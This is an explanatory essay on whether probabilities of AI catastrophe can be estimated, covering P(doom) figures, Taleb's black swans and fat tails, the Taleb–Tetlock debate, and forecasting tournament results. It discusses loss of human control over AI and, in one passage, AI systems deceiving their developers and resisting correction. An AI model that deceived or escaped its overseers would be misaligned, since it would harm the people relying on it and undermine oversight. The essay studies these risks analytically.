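# Black swan arguments about forecasting AI catastrophe

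## What a black swan is, and which AI forecasts it is used against

A black swan, as the essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb uses the term, is an event with large consequences that a given observer neither expects nor models. People draw opposite conclusions from the idea when they argue about artificial intelligence. Some hold that nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, so published estimates of the danger deserve no weight. Others agree that nobody can estimate it, but conclude that developers should have to show their systems are safe before building them. Still others reply that an AI catastrophe would not be a black swan, because researchers have warned of one for years.

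### The dispute of September 2026

Most people first heard these estimates in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their colleague Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. All three posts appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

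Fortune (2026) counted the episode as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of those companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. But Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and the argument soon turned to policy. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had published an essay on pacing frontier AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both said they wanted to pace development too, according to *P(doom)* by the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026).

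Journalists have reported Hubinger's figure alongside older ones. People in the field call such a number a P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several, which vary very widely.

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Time limit in the report | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade | Axios |
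| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | none | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
| Elon Musk | around 20% | "doom", unspecified | none | Scribner |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "doom", unspecified | none | Scribner |

Yann LeCun, like Hinton a pioneer of neural networks, gave no number and said only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

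These figures do not measure the same thing. Some people mean literal extinction by "doom", as Scribner notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Amodei could consistently hold that there is a 25% chance of things going very badly and a 5% chance of extinction, so the table doesn't show whether he is more worried than Hubinger. Marks's phrase is similarly ambiguous. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what outcomes could be similarly bad to extinction and found no answer in the public discussion.

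Time limits get lost even more easily. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The Irish Times headline *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) made the deadline about six years earlier, and so did *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which was written to criticise the number. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1% a year, since $1 - 0.9^{1/10} \approx 0.0105$, and roughly 3.4% by the start of 2030. A 10% chance by 2030, continued at the same yearly rate, would mean about 27% over the decade. Hubinger probably did not have an even spread in mind. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also said current risks are low, which shifts most of his 10% towards the later years.

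### Taleb's definition

The name comes from the belief, universal in the Old World before Europeans reached Australia, that all swans were white. The sighting of a single black swan refuted a belief that millions of sightings had supported. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb defines a black swan as an event with three attributes. It is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. And people make up explanations for it afterwards, so it looks predictable in hindsight. A black swan can also be a happy event, or something everyone expected that doesn't happen.

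The last attribute is easy to overlook, and it makes learning from past disasters harder. Historians will find warnings after a catastrophe, so those warnings are weak evidence that a reasonable person could have picked them out beforehand.

Taleb's best-known illustration is a turkey that people feed for 1,000 days. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb 2008), each day adds to the bird's statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare. Suppose the turkey used Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another safe day, after $n$ safe days in a row, at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. On the evening of day 1,000 its estimate would be 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%, its highest yet. The next day the butcher comes. The turkey's arithmetic was correct, but it didn't know why people were feeding it, and another thousand feedings would not have revealed the reason.

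Taleb (2020) writes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that the turkey's slaughter is a white swan for the butcher, who knew the date all along. He treats this dependence on the observer as a central property of the concept, and he regards the search for an "objective" black swan, the same for everyone, as the worst misreading of his book. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the men who planned them. Expecting an event can also prevent it. If the authorities had thought the attack likely enough to fit aircraft with locked, bulletproof cockpit doors, that attack would not have taken place.

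Whether an AI catastrophe would be a black swan depends on whose expectations are meant. Hubinger could hardly call it unexpected, since he puts the chance of extinction above one in ten, but it could be unexpected for a pension fund that plans for 2070 without considering AI.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, tried to make part of this precise. They compare a mathematical model of the world as it is with the same world as a person perceives it. They define a black swan as a combination of situation and action that the person believes impossible but that has a small probability of occurring, and whose payoff the person overestimates. Such an event can happen without any change in the world. Their example is the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt within 72 hours in 2008. They say its capacity to absorb losses, which the US government put at 11.7%,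 stayed constant over those three days, and only investors' perception changed. This is a useful corrective to the view that black swans come from a changing environment. But the definition works only for someone who can compare the perceived probabilities with the true ones, and nobody has the true ones for AI catastrophe. Taleb thinks an objective probabilistic model of black swans is impossible.

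### Thin tails and fat tails

Much of Taleb's technical work concerns how often extreme values occur and how much they matter. In a thin-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare so quickly that no single one can shift the average of a large sample by much. In a fat-tailed distribution, a few extreme values account for much of the total.

Human height has thin tails. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely explanation is that both are about 2.05 metres tall, not that one is 4 metres and the other 10 centimetres. Taleb gives the arithmetic for the bell curve in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. The probability of a value more than three standard deviations above the average is 0.00135, so the probability of two in a row is about 1.8 in a million. The probability of a single value more than six standard deviations above the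 average is about one in a billion. Two values beyond three standard deviations are therefore about 1,800 times more likely than one beyond six.

A long period without extreme events does not establish that a distribution has thin tails, because fat-tailed distributions can produce such periods too. In *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, Taleb told the podcaster Joseph Walker that we can rule out a person five kilometres tall because we understand the biology. Where no known mechanism limits how extreme an event can be, he would assume fat tails.

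Deaths in war follow the other pattern. Voronoi's *Deaths from Conventional Wars (1800–2011)* charts soldiers killed, and most of the wars killed several thousand each, too few to be easily visible on it. The Korean War killed several hundred thousand combatants, the First World War more than 7 million and the Second more than 21 million. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, also counted civilians, in 565 conflicts over two thousand years, and their middle estimates for the world wars are 15 million and 73 million. The tail in their data is so heavy that the average death toll at first looks infinite, but it must be finite because no war can kill more people than are alive. After accounting for that limit, they found that the true average is at least one and a half times the average of the recorded wars. Averaging the historical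 record therefore underestimates the danger, because a limited record is likely to miss the worst that can happen.

According to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued that the largest wars need no special kind of cause and grow out of ordinary ones through a series of decisions by people who do not want to stop fighting. But no recorded war has come close to causing human extinction. Relative to population, the deadliest conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data is the Three Kingdoms period in China, which killed about 19% of the people then alive.

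Taleb distinguishes black swans from fat tails, though many people treat the terms as synonyms. He writes that black swans result from incomplete knowledge, and "it is just that fat tails make them worse", because a surprise in a fat-tailed domain can be so much larger. An extreme event in such a domain need not be a black swan. A historian who knows the statistics of war will not be astonished by a war deadlier than any before it. A black swan can also be a small event, like the turkey's slaughter, which astonishes the turkey but kills only one bird.

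Critics of AI forecasts treat two complaints as one. The first is that the forecaster has left out possibilities that nobody has thought of. The second is that the possible harm varies so widely in size that past experience is a poor guide to it. Strictly speaking, only the first concerns black swans.

Two related terms describe less surprising events. A grey swan is a rare, extreme event that people can imagine and partly model, though they cannot predict its timing and size well. A gray rhino, the writer Michele Wucker's term, is a probable, high-impact danger that people neglect even though they can see it coming.

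### The forecasts under attack

Critics use the black swan argument against three kinds of forecast. One kind is the personal P(doom) figure, such as Hubinger's or Amodei's, which comes from one individual's judgement, usually without any published calculation. Hinton told CNN, in an interview that Scribner quotes, that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that he called 10% "not unreasonable" to the BBC and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

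In forecasting tournaments and panels, each forecaster gives a probability that the same precisely worded event will happen by a fixed date. The organisers then combine these probabilities, often by taking the median. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did much to develop this approach. It removes the vagueness about outcomes and deadlines that undermines the comparison between Hubinger's and Amodei's estimates, but it does not by itself give forecasters more evidence.

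To build a timeline model, a researcher picks a measure of what AI systems can do, fits a trend to past results, adds assumptions about how the pace will change, and calculates when the trend will reach a stated level. The result is a date or a range of dates, not a probability of disaster, but the dates affect estimates of that probability. For example, someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 has little reason to assign a 10% chance to superintelligence causing human extinction before 2036.

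The objection applies differently to each of the three. Someone who gives a personal estimate can add a few percentage points for possibilities she hasn't thought of, though others can't see how many she added. A timeline model accounts only for what the modeller included.

### What the disagreement is about

Shendruk thinks Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim without data behind it. Readers also can't tell from the number alone whether it expresses ignorance or a measured risk. According to Axios, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears it as if an aircraft maker's head of safety had warned of a one-in-ten chance that the company's next generation of planes would end in catastrophe.

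People who agree that the numbers are worthless can still disagree about what to do. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he does not know how worried to be and the stakes are so high. He notes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That calculation depends on the size of the cut rather than the overall level of risk, but the cut is a difference between two probabilities that nobody knows how to measure. Someone else could take the same uncertainty as a reason to work on harms that are easier to observe.

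When the bank Société Générale published a regular chart of "black swan" risks, Udland (2014), in *Nassim Taleb*, objected that an event cannot be a black swan once someone has acknowledged that it is possible. By that test, an AI catastrophe stopped being a black swan long ago for Hinton and Hubinger, and in September 2026 for a good part of the public. Whether the test is right depends on how much a person must foresee for an event not to be a black swan, because someone can expect a disaster for years without any idea of how it will happen.

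## The case that the probability of AI catastrophe cannot be estimated

Scribner wrote in September 2026 that there is "no scientific way" to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. People can agree with this for quite different reasons. Taleb's main complaint is about the size of disasters, and it would stand even if forecasters got every probability right. Other critics say that nobody has the evidence needed to estimate the probability. Taleb's mathematics is mostly irrelevant to this second complaint, though people often cite it in support.

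### The size of the harm

Suppose a forecaster says that an event has a 1% chance of killing more than 100,000 people, and suppose she is right. Anyone preparing for the event also needs to know how many people die, on average, in the cases where the toll passes 100,000. The usual model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. In it, a toll that has passed a threshold $K$ goes on to pass a higher number $x$ with probability $(K/x)^a$. The exponent $a$ sets how fast large tolls become rare, and a lower exponent means a fatter tail. For $a$ above 1, the average toll beyond the threshold is

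$$E[X \mid X>K] = K + \int_K^\infty \left(\frac{K}{x}\right)^a dx = \frac{aK}{a-1}.$$

With $a = 2$ the average is 200,000 deaths, and with $a = 1.1$ it is 1.1 million. The forecaster's 1% chance is correct in both cases, but multiplying it by these averages gives 2,000 and 11,000 expected deaths, a more than fivefold difference.

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) compares losses under a bell curve and under a Pareto tail. Under a bell curve, the average loss beyond a high threshold is barely more than the threshold itself, so multiplying the threshold by the probability of exceeding it gives roughly the right expected loss from such events. Under a Pareto tail with exponent $a$, the average stays at $a/(a-1)$ times the threshold however high the threshold goes. There is therefore no typical disaster, and nobody can tell from a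 word like "collapse" how much to prepare for.

The probability of an extreme event can even fall while the expected loss from it grows. A bet that pays a fixed sum if a price passes some distant level loses value when the tails get fatter. Taleb told Walker that inexperienced option traders expect the opposite. Fewer moves reach the level, but those that do go much further. A forecaster who tracked only the probability would therefore report that the danger was shrinking.

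*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) explains how fat tails can arise from growth. If an epidemic grows at a continuous rate of 10% a day, cases multiply by about 400 in 60 days ($e^{6}$). At 12% they multiply by about 1,340, so a small error in the growth rate produces a large error in the predicted number of cases. More generally, if the exponent $r$ in $X = e^r$ follows an exponential distribution with parameter $\lambda$, then the chance that $X$ exceeds $x$ is $x^{-\lambda}$, so $X$ has a Pareto tail even though $r$ does not.

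Estimates of the average improve very slowly with more data. For a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1.13 (the "80/20" rule), Taleb and colleagues say it would take $10^{14}$ observations to make the average as reliable as 30 observations make it under a bell curve. With an exponent of 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, so the sample average never settles on a finite value. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, also treats such variables as unpredictable.

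They think the exponent $a$ can still be estimated fairly quickly from extreme events, and Cirillo and Taleb had centuries of wars and pandemics to estimate it from. Nobody has a record of AI disasters with death tolls in the hundreds of thousands, so for AI we would have to guess whether $a$ is 2 or 1.1, as well as guessing the probability.

### Extinction as a yes-or-no event

A death toll cannot exceed the size of the population, though Taleb says analysts can in practice ignore this limit if it is remote enough. But how remote it is depends on the threshold. The table gives the average toll beyond each of three thresholds, assuming a population of 8 billion and counting any larger toll in the model as 8 billion. It includes an exponent of 0.5, roughly what Taleb told Walker he had found for pandemics.

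| Threshold | $a = 2$ | $a = 1.1$ | $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths, no ceiling | 200,000 | 1.1 million | infinite |
| 100,000 deaths | 200,000 | 780,000 | 56 million |
| 800 million deaths (10% of humanity) | 1.5 billion | 2.4 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Extinction | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |

At the lowest threshold, the tail makes a very large difference even with the ceiling. At 10% of humanity, the usual threshold for an AI catastrophe in forecasting tournaments, the gap between $a = 2$ and $a = 1.1$ shrinks to a factor of 1.6. For extinction there is no gap, because everyone dies whatever the value of $a$.

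Taleb had accepted the general point years earlier. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguish yes-or-no events ("binaries") from exposures whose payoff varies with the size of the event. They write that varying exposures are sensitive to black swans and to errors in the model, while binaries are "largely immune to them". Human extinction is a clear binary, but a P(doom) that also covers "similarly bad outcomes" is not, since the collapse of a civilisation can kill ten million people or five billion.

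Because a probability lies between 0 and 1, a forecast can be off by only so many percentage points, but a small error in points can still mean a large error in expected deaths. Estimates of 0.1% and 10% differ by less than ten percentage points, yet with 8 billion lives at stake they imply 8 million and 800 million expected deaths. Fat tails don't cause that hundredfold gap, and closing it would take better evidence about the probability.

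### The exchange between Taleb and Tetlock

Taleb and Tetlock later fell out in the *International Journal of Forecasting* over the value of yes-or-no forecasts. In their article on single point forecasts, written about COVID-19, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argued that forecasters who had missed the pandemic's toll and critics who mocked them for it were both wrong, because a single number describes a fat-tailed process poorly even when it turns out right. They attacked superforecasting in passing, calling it a "masquerade" that used sports-like tournaments to assess tail risks that call for extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with rare maxima.

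Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that this had never been the goal. US intelligence agencies had sponsored the tournaments to improve analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers picked events that experts thought 10% to 90% likely. They concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer, though nobody knows how quickly. Anyone who cites superforecasters on human extinction is relying on them well outside the 10% to 90% range.

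Taleb and colleagues had admitted that some warnings are frivolous, and had demanded precaution only for processes that multiply, such as contagion, and that threaten the whole system. Tetlock and colleagues asked how anyone can tell serious warnings from frivolous ones without judging how probable the harms are. People have told worst-case stories about genetically modified crops and about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. If nobody can dismiss such a story as too improbable to act on, any vocal group can veto any technology. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that thresholds for precaution depend on unstated probability estimates, and that if people are going to use such estimates anyway, they may as well try to improve them.

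Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered mostly with mathematics. Write $P_K$ for the probability that the toll passes $K$, and $G_K$ for the expected deaths from events beyond $K$. Then

$$G_K = K P_K + \int_K^\infty P_x\,dx.$$

In the example above, $K P_K$ is 1,000 deaths for any value of the exponent $a$. The integral adds another 1,000 if $a = 2$ and 10,000 if $a = 1.1$. They conclude that being good at predicting $P_K$ "provides no information" on $G_K$.

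That goes too far. If the exponent stays the same, doubling the probability doubles the expected deaths, so a better estimate of $P_K$ has some value, which depends on how well anyone knows the shape of the tail. Taleb and colleagues also asked whether refining the estimated probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision, and it probably wouldn't. But Tetlock, Lu and Mellers had asked what a prudent president would have done if briefings in late 2019 had raised his probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%, and that increase could have changed his decisions a good deal.

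The two camps disagree about what the 2013 paper said. Tetlock's side remembers it calling their programmes complementary, while Taleb's side says it called them the opposite for fat-tailed variables. According to its abstract, hedging one kind of exposure with the other "can be disastrous", which fits the account from Taleb's side better.

Taleb's side gives a thin answer to the objection that precaution relies on tacit probabilities. They write that understanding a class of distributions is different from forecasting. This works for pandemics, because everyone agrees that infections multiply, but people dispute whether the danger from AI belongs to that class. Taleb told Walker that fears of machines multiplying and taking over were "a stretch of the imagination". It is hard to read this as anything but a judgement that the event is improbable, which is the kind of judgement Tetlock and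 his colleagues said precaution requires.

### No reference class and no theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction by AI well. They say a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can count similar past events, deduce the probability from a theory they both trust, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement.

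Car insurers estimate risk from accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a somewhat different reference class might change the estimate by 20%, which is accurate enough for setting a premium. Geopolitical questions are harder, but Tetlock has defended using reference classes for them too. A Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, but it could also be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction from AI much closer to unique. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is informative about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

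Scientists can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, even though no human has seen one. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and can extrapolate from the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin global agriculture. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no equivalent theory. Some modellers assume that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if they are right, the assumption helps predict when such a system will arrive, but not whether people would lose control of it.

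So the forecaster is left with her judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that a good record of forecasting elections doesn't help much, because the skill may not carry over to something as different as AI catastrophe, and rare events give almost no chance to check whether it does.

The contrast with asteroids is convincing, but many of the risks that governments manage are more like AI than like asteroids. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI researchers' warnings with those of the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, and officials have to work with rough and contested expert estimates when doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good argument for listening to the warnings, but it doesn't make a figure like 10% accurate. The *Challenger*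 engineers also at least had damaged seals from earlier flights to examine.

Estimates can differ widely even when they use the same method. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of existential hazard. Two of them used the same simple model for the same risk, a pandemic started by laboratory research on influenza, and differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues still want estimates, because governments have to rank dangers somehow, but they want more of them to come from structured consultation of experts.

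The forum essay *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* (2026) argues that further evidence might not bring AI forecasters closer to agreement. By Bayes' rule, the odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under one theory than under the other. If a theory of doom and a theory of safety predict everything seen so far equally well, the ratio is 1 and nobody has reason to change their odds. A commenter objected that the everyday world already contains plenty of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, and that aliens who saw a moon-sized meteor approaching their planet could work out the danger without having been hit before. The author replied that the aliens would know the mechanism, while people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism.

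The argument depends on the ratio being almost exactly 1. Twenty independent observations, each only 1.5 times as probable under one theory as under the other, would shift the odds by a factor of more than 3,000. The theories would have to agree on how often AI systems deceive their developers and how well attempts to correct them work, as well as on the world's survival so far. The author proposes that the two camps agree in advance on precursors that would count as evidence for one side. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly accepts estimates of how often current alignment techniques fail, which people can check, but objects to turning them into "15% chance of extinction".

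### Unknown unknowns

A forecaster can also be wrong because of something she never considered. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to an estimate. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at $p$, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a chance $f$ of being flawed, and the risk is $q$ when it is, the full probability is

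$$(1-f)\,p + f\,q.$$

Say the argument yields one in a million, has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The total is

$$0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.000101,$$

or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if all journals got the scrutiny of the top ones, and studies of hospitals that imply dose errors in 1–2% of administrations.

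This argument from unknown unknowns is probably the best one against anyone who calls AI catastrophe practically impossible. But as Ord and colleagues point out, it also applies to people who are almost certain of catastrophe. Suppose Yampolskiy's argument for a 99.99% probability of doom has the same 1% chance of a flaw, and the risk is the same 1% if it is flawed. The probability of doom then falls to 99.0%, and the chance of avoiding it rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

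The formula gives little guidance for mid-range probabilities. If Hubinger's reasoning had a 20% chance of being flawed, his 10% would become 8.2% with a fallback risk of 1%, and 18% with a fallback risk of 50%. Somebody has to choose the fallback risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, or the risk if it is. Independent arguments help more, because if two each have a 1% chance of a flaw, both are flawed in only one in 10,000 cases. But arguments about AI often share assumptions, such as how quickly capabilities will grow, so if one is flawed, the others may well be too.

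### Probabilities for unique events

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, defends giving probabilities for events that happen at most once. He argues that everyone accepts sentences like "people probably won't land on Mars before 2050", and that a percentage is a clearer way to say the same kind of thing. "Very unlikely" could describe either a human landing on Pluto by 2050 or a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, though the second is far less likely. A probability also needn't express how much its author knows. You would give heads a 50% chance with a fair coin, and also with a coin weighted in a direction you don't know.

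When people say AI is too poorly understood to estimate the risk, he replies that someone with no knowledge at all should say 50%. Most people find that absurd as a probability of extinction, which he takes as proof that they do know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world.

This reply has two weaknesses. First, the 50% depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If the options are extinction, collapse and survival, total ignorance would suggest a probability of one third for each. Second, humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks, because no one would be around to record a past extinction. Beard and colleagues call this the "anthropic shadow". But he is still right that people who refuse to give a number act as if the risk were high or low.

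Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, prefers to show how much is unknown. He imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence supports a star on one side, so the Belief in a star is one in six. It rules out a star on only two sides, so the Plausibility of a star is four in six. Someone who estimates a 25% chance of extinction might have strong evidence for and against it, with a Plausibility of 25%, or almost no evidence, with a Plausibility of 99.7%.

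When Lohn's method combines experts' estimates, the result depends heavily on how the rest of each expert's answer is interpreted. If two experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe and the rest stands for ignorance, their joint Belief is 32%. If the rest stands for confidence that no catastrophe will happen, one common rule gives about 4%. Lohn admits that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts "to quantify the unknowable". In practice, the method helps by making analysts ask experts whether they meant ignorance or confidence that no catastrophe will happen.

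Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that a unique event can in principle be given a probability, and they do not object to AI risk forecasts as an academic exercise or an aid to private decisions. They argue that current estimates lack the justification a government needs before it restricts what people may do, though they allow that this could change. Alexander grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars landings. The two sides still disagree about whether governments should give such tentative estimates any weight when making policy.

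## What the record of tournaments and timeline models shows

When critics say nobody can estimate the odds of AI catastrophe, forecasters reply that a numerical estimate is still useful. Others can dispute a specific figure, such as 2% by 2050, and the forecaster can revise it as she learns more. A warning of "a serious risk" is too vague to turn out wrong. Some forecasts can now be checked against what happened, though these concern the pace of AI progress rather than catastrophe.

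### Estimates from tournaments and panels

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for rationales that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts about distant events, such as those for 2100, could not be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers to those questions.

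The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. AI as Normal Technology reports that the experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter saying 0.25% or less and another quarter saying 12% or more. Few people changed their minds after months of argument, even though they could earn money by persuading others. The paper adds that if a later tournament produces closer agreement, that may be because everyone now knows the published medians and expects others to stay near them.

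The Institute tried again with 22 people it chose because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the exercise, and the journal version is Rosenberg and Karger's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Neither side changed its estimate much, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI, so a few more years of AI news may leave most of the gap.

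In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts about AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused by AI that kills at least 10% of humanity. In September it launched AIRO, a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading AI models. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the figures for both the panel and the dashboard.

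| Forecasters | Asked | Outcome | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | extinction from AI | – | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | extinction from AI | – | 3% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO | September 2026 | AI catastrophe | 6% | 12.3% |

The panel's 5% is for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, which is more probable than one that kills everybody, so it doesn't show that experts have become more worried since 2022. The panel and AIRO can be compared more directly. AIRO's figure for 2050 is three times the panel's 2%, but the four models' separate forecasts ran from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, so the panel's figure falls inside their range. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the Institute's forecasting benchmark. That is a reason to take the models as seriously as superforecasters,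 but the Institute can only grade questions that have resolved, and nobody knows how well either group judges a catastrophe decades away. The models have probably learned from the published human forecasts, in which case they are not an independent check.

### Can a good record support a small probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasters' scores can show how well they estimate small probabilities. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always states the true probability. The other does the same, except that she never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about $10^8$ questions for the perfect forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. With the Brier score, the squared difference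 between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), it would take about $10^{12}$.

These numbers rest on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions, in which case most of the difference in their scores comes from the luck of who got the easier ones. But tournament organisers put the same questions to everyone. The two forecasters would then give identical answers and get identical scores wherever the true probability is above 1%, and that luck would cancel out.

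The calculation for this case is this reference's own. Write $\varepsilon$ for the 1% floor. On a question with a true probability $p$ below $\varepsilon$, the perfect forecaster's average lead in logarithmic score is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over all $p$ from 0 to $\varepsilon$, this comes to about $\varepsilon/4$, or 0.0025. The variance of the lead is also about $\varepsilon/4$. For a 95% chance of being ahead after $N$ questions, the expected total lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which gives

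$$N \approx 1.645^2 \times \frac{\varepsilon/4}{(\varepsilon/4)^2} = 1.645^2 \times \frac{4}{\varepsilon} \approx 1{,}100.$$

Only one question in a hundred has a true probability that low, so the pair would need to answer about 110,000 questions of all kinds. Using the Brier score instead gives about 800 low-probability questions and 80,000 in total. These figures are approximate because only five or six of the 1,100 unlikely events would happen. But the organisers could pick out the useful questions without knowing any true probabilities, by taking the ones on which the two forecasters disagree.

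Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call a systematic overestimate of tail risks "simply empirically undetectable". Their point mostly holds in practice, because the 2022 tournament had only 172 questions and nobody has asked a thousand independent questions about unlikely events involving AI. A thousand questions about improbable coups and earthquakes would fairly test small probabilities in general, but the reference-class problem would remain.

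They also argue that scoring rules push estimates upwards, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens. Someone who can't decide between 0.1% and 10% does best by reporting the average, about 5%, even though 1% might feel more like the middle of her range. If she finds the two figures equally believable, 5% is also the probability she should act on, so this isn't really a bias.

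### Forecasts of AI progress

Thirty-eight of the tournament's questions have resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

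The four outcomes probably share a cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of large language models, so they are closer to one test than to four. If they had been independent, they would have been about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence in the experts' favour. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were also too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

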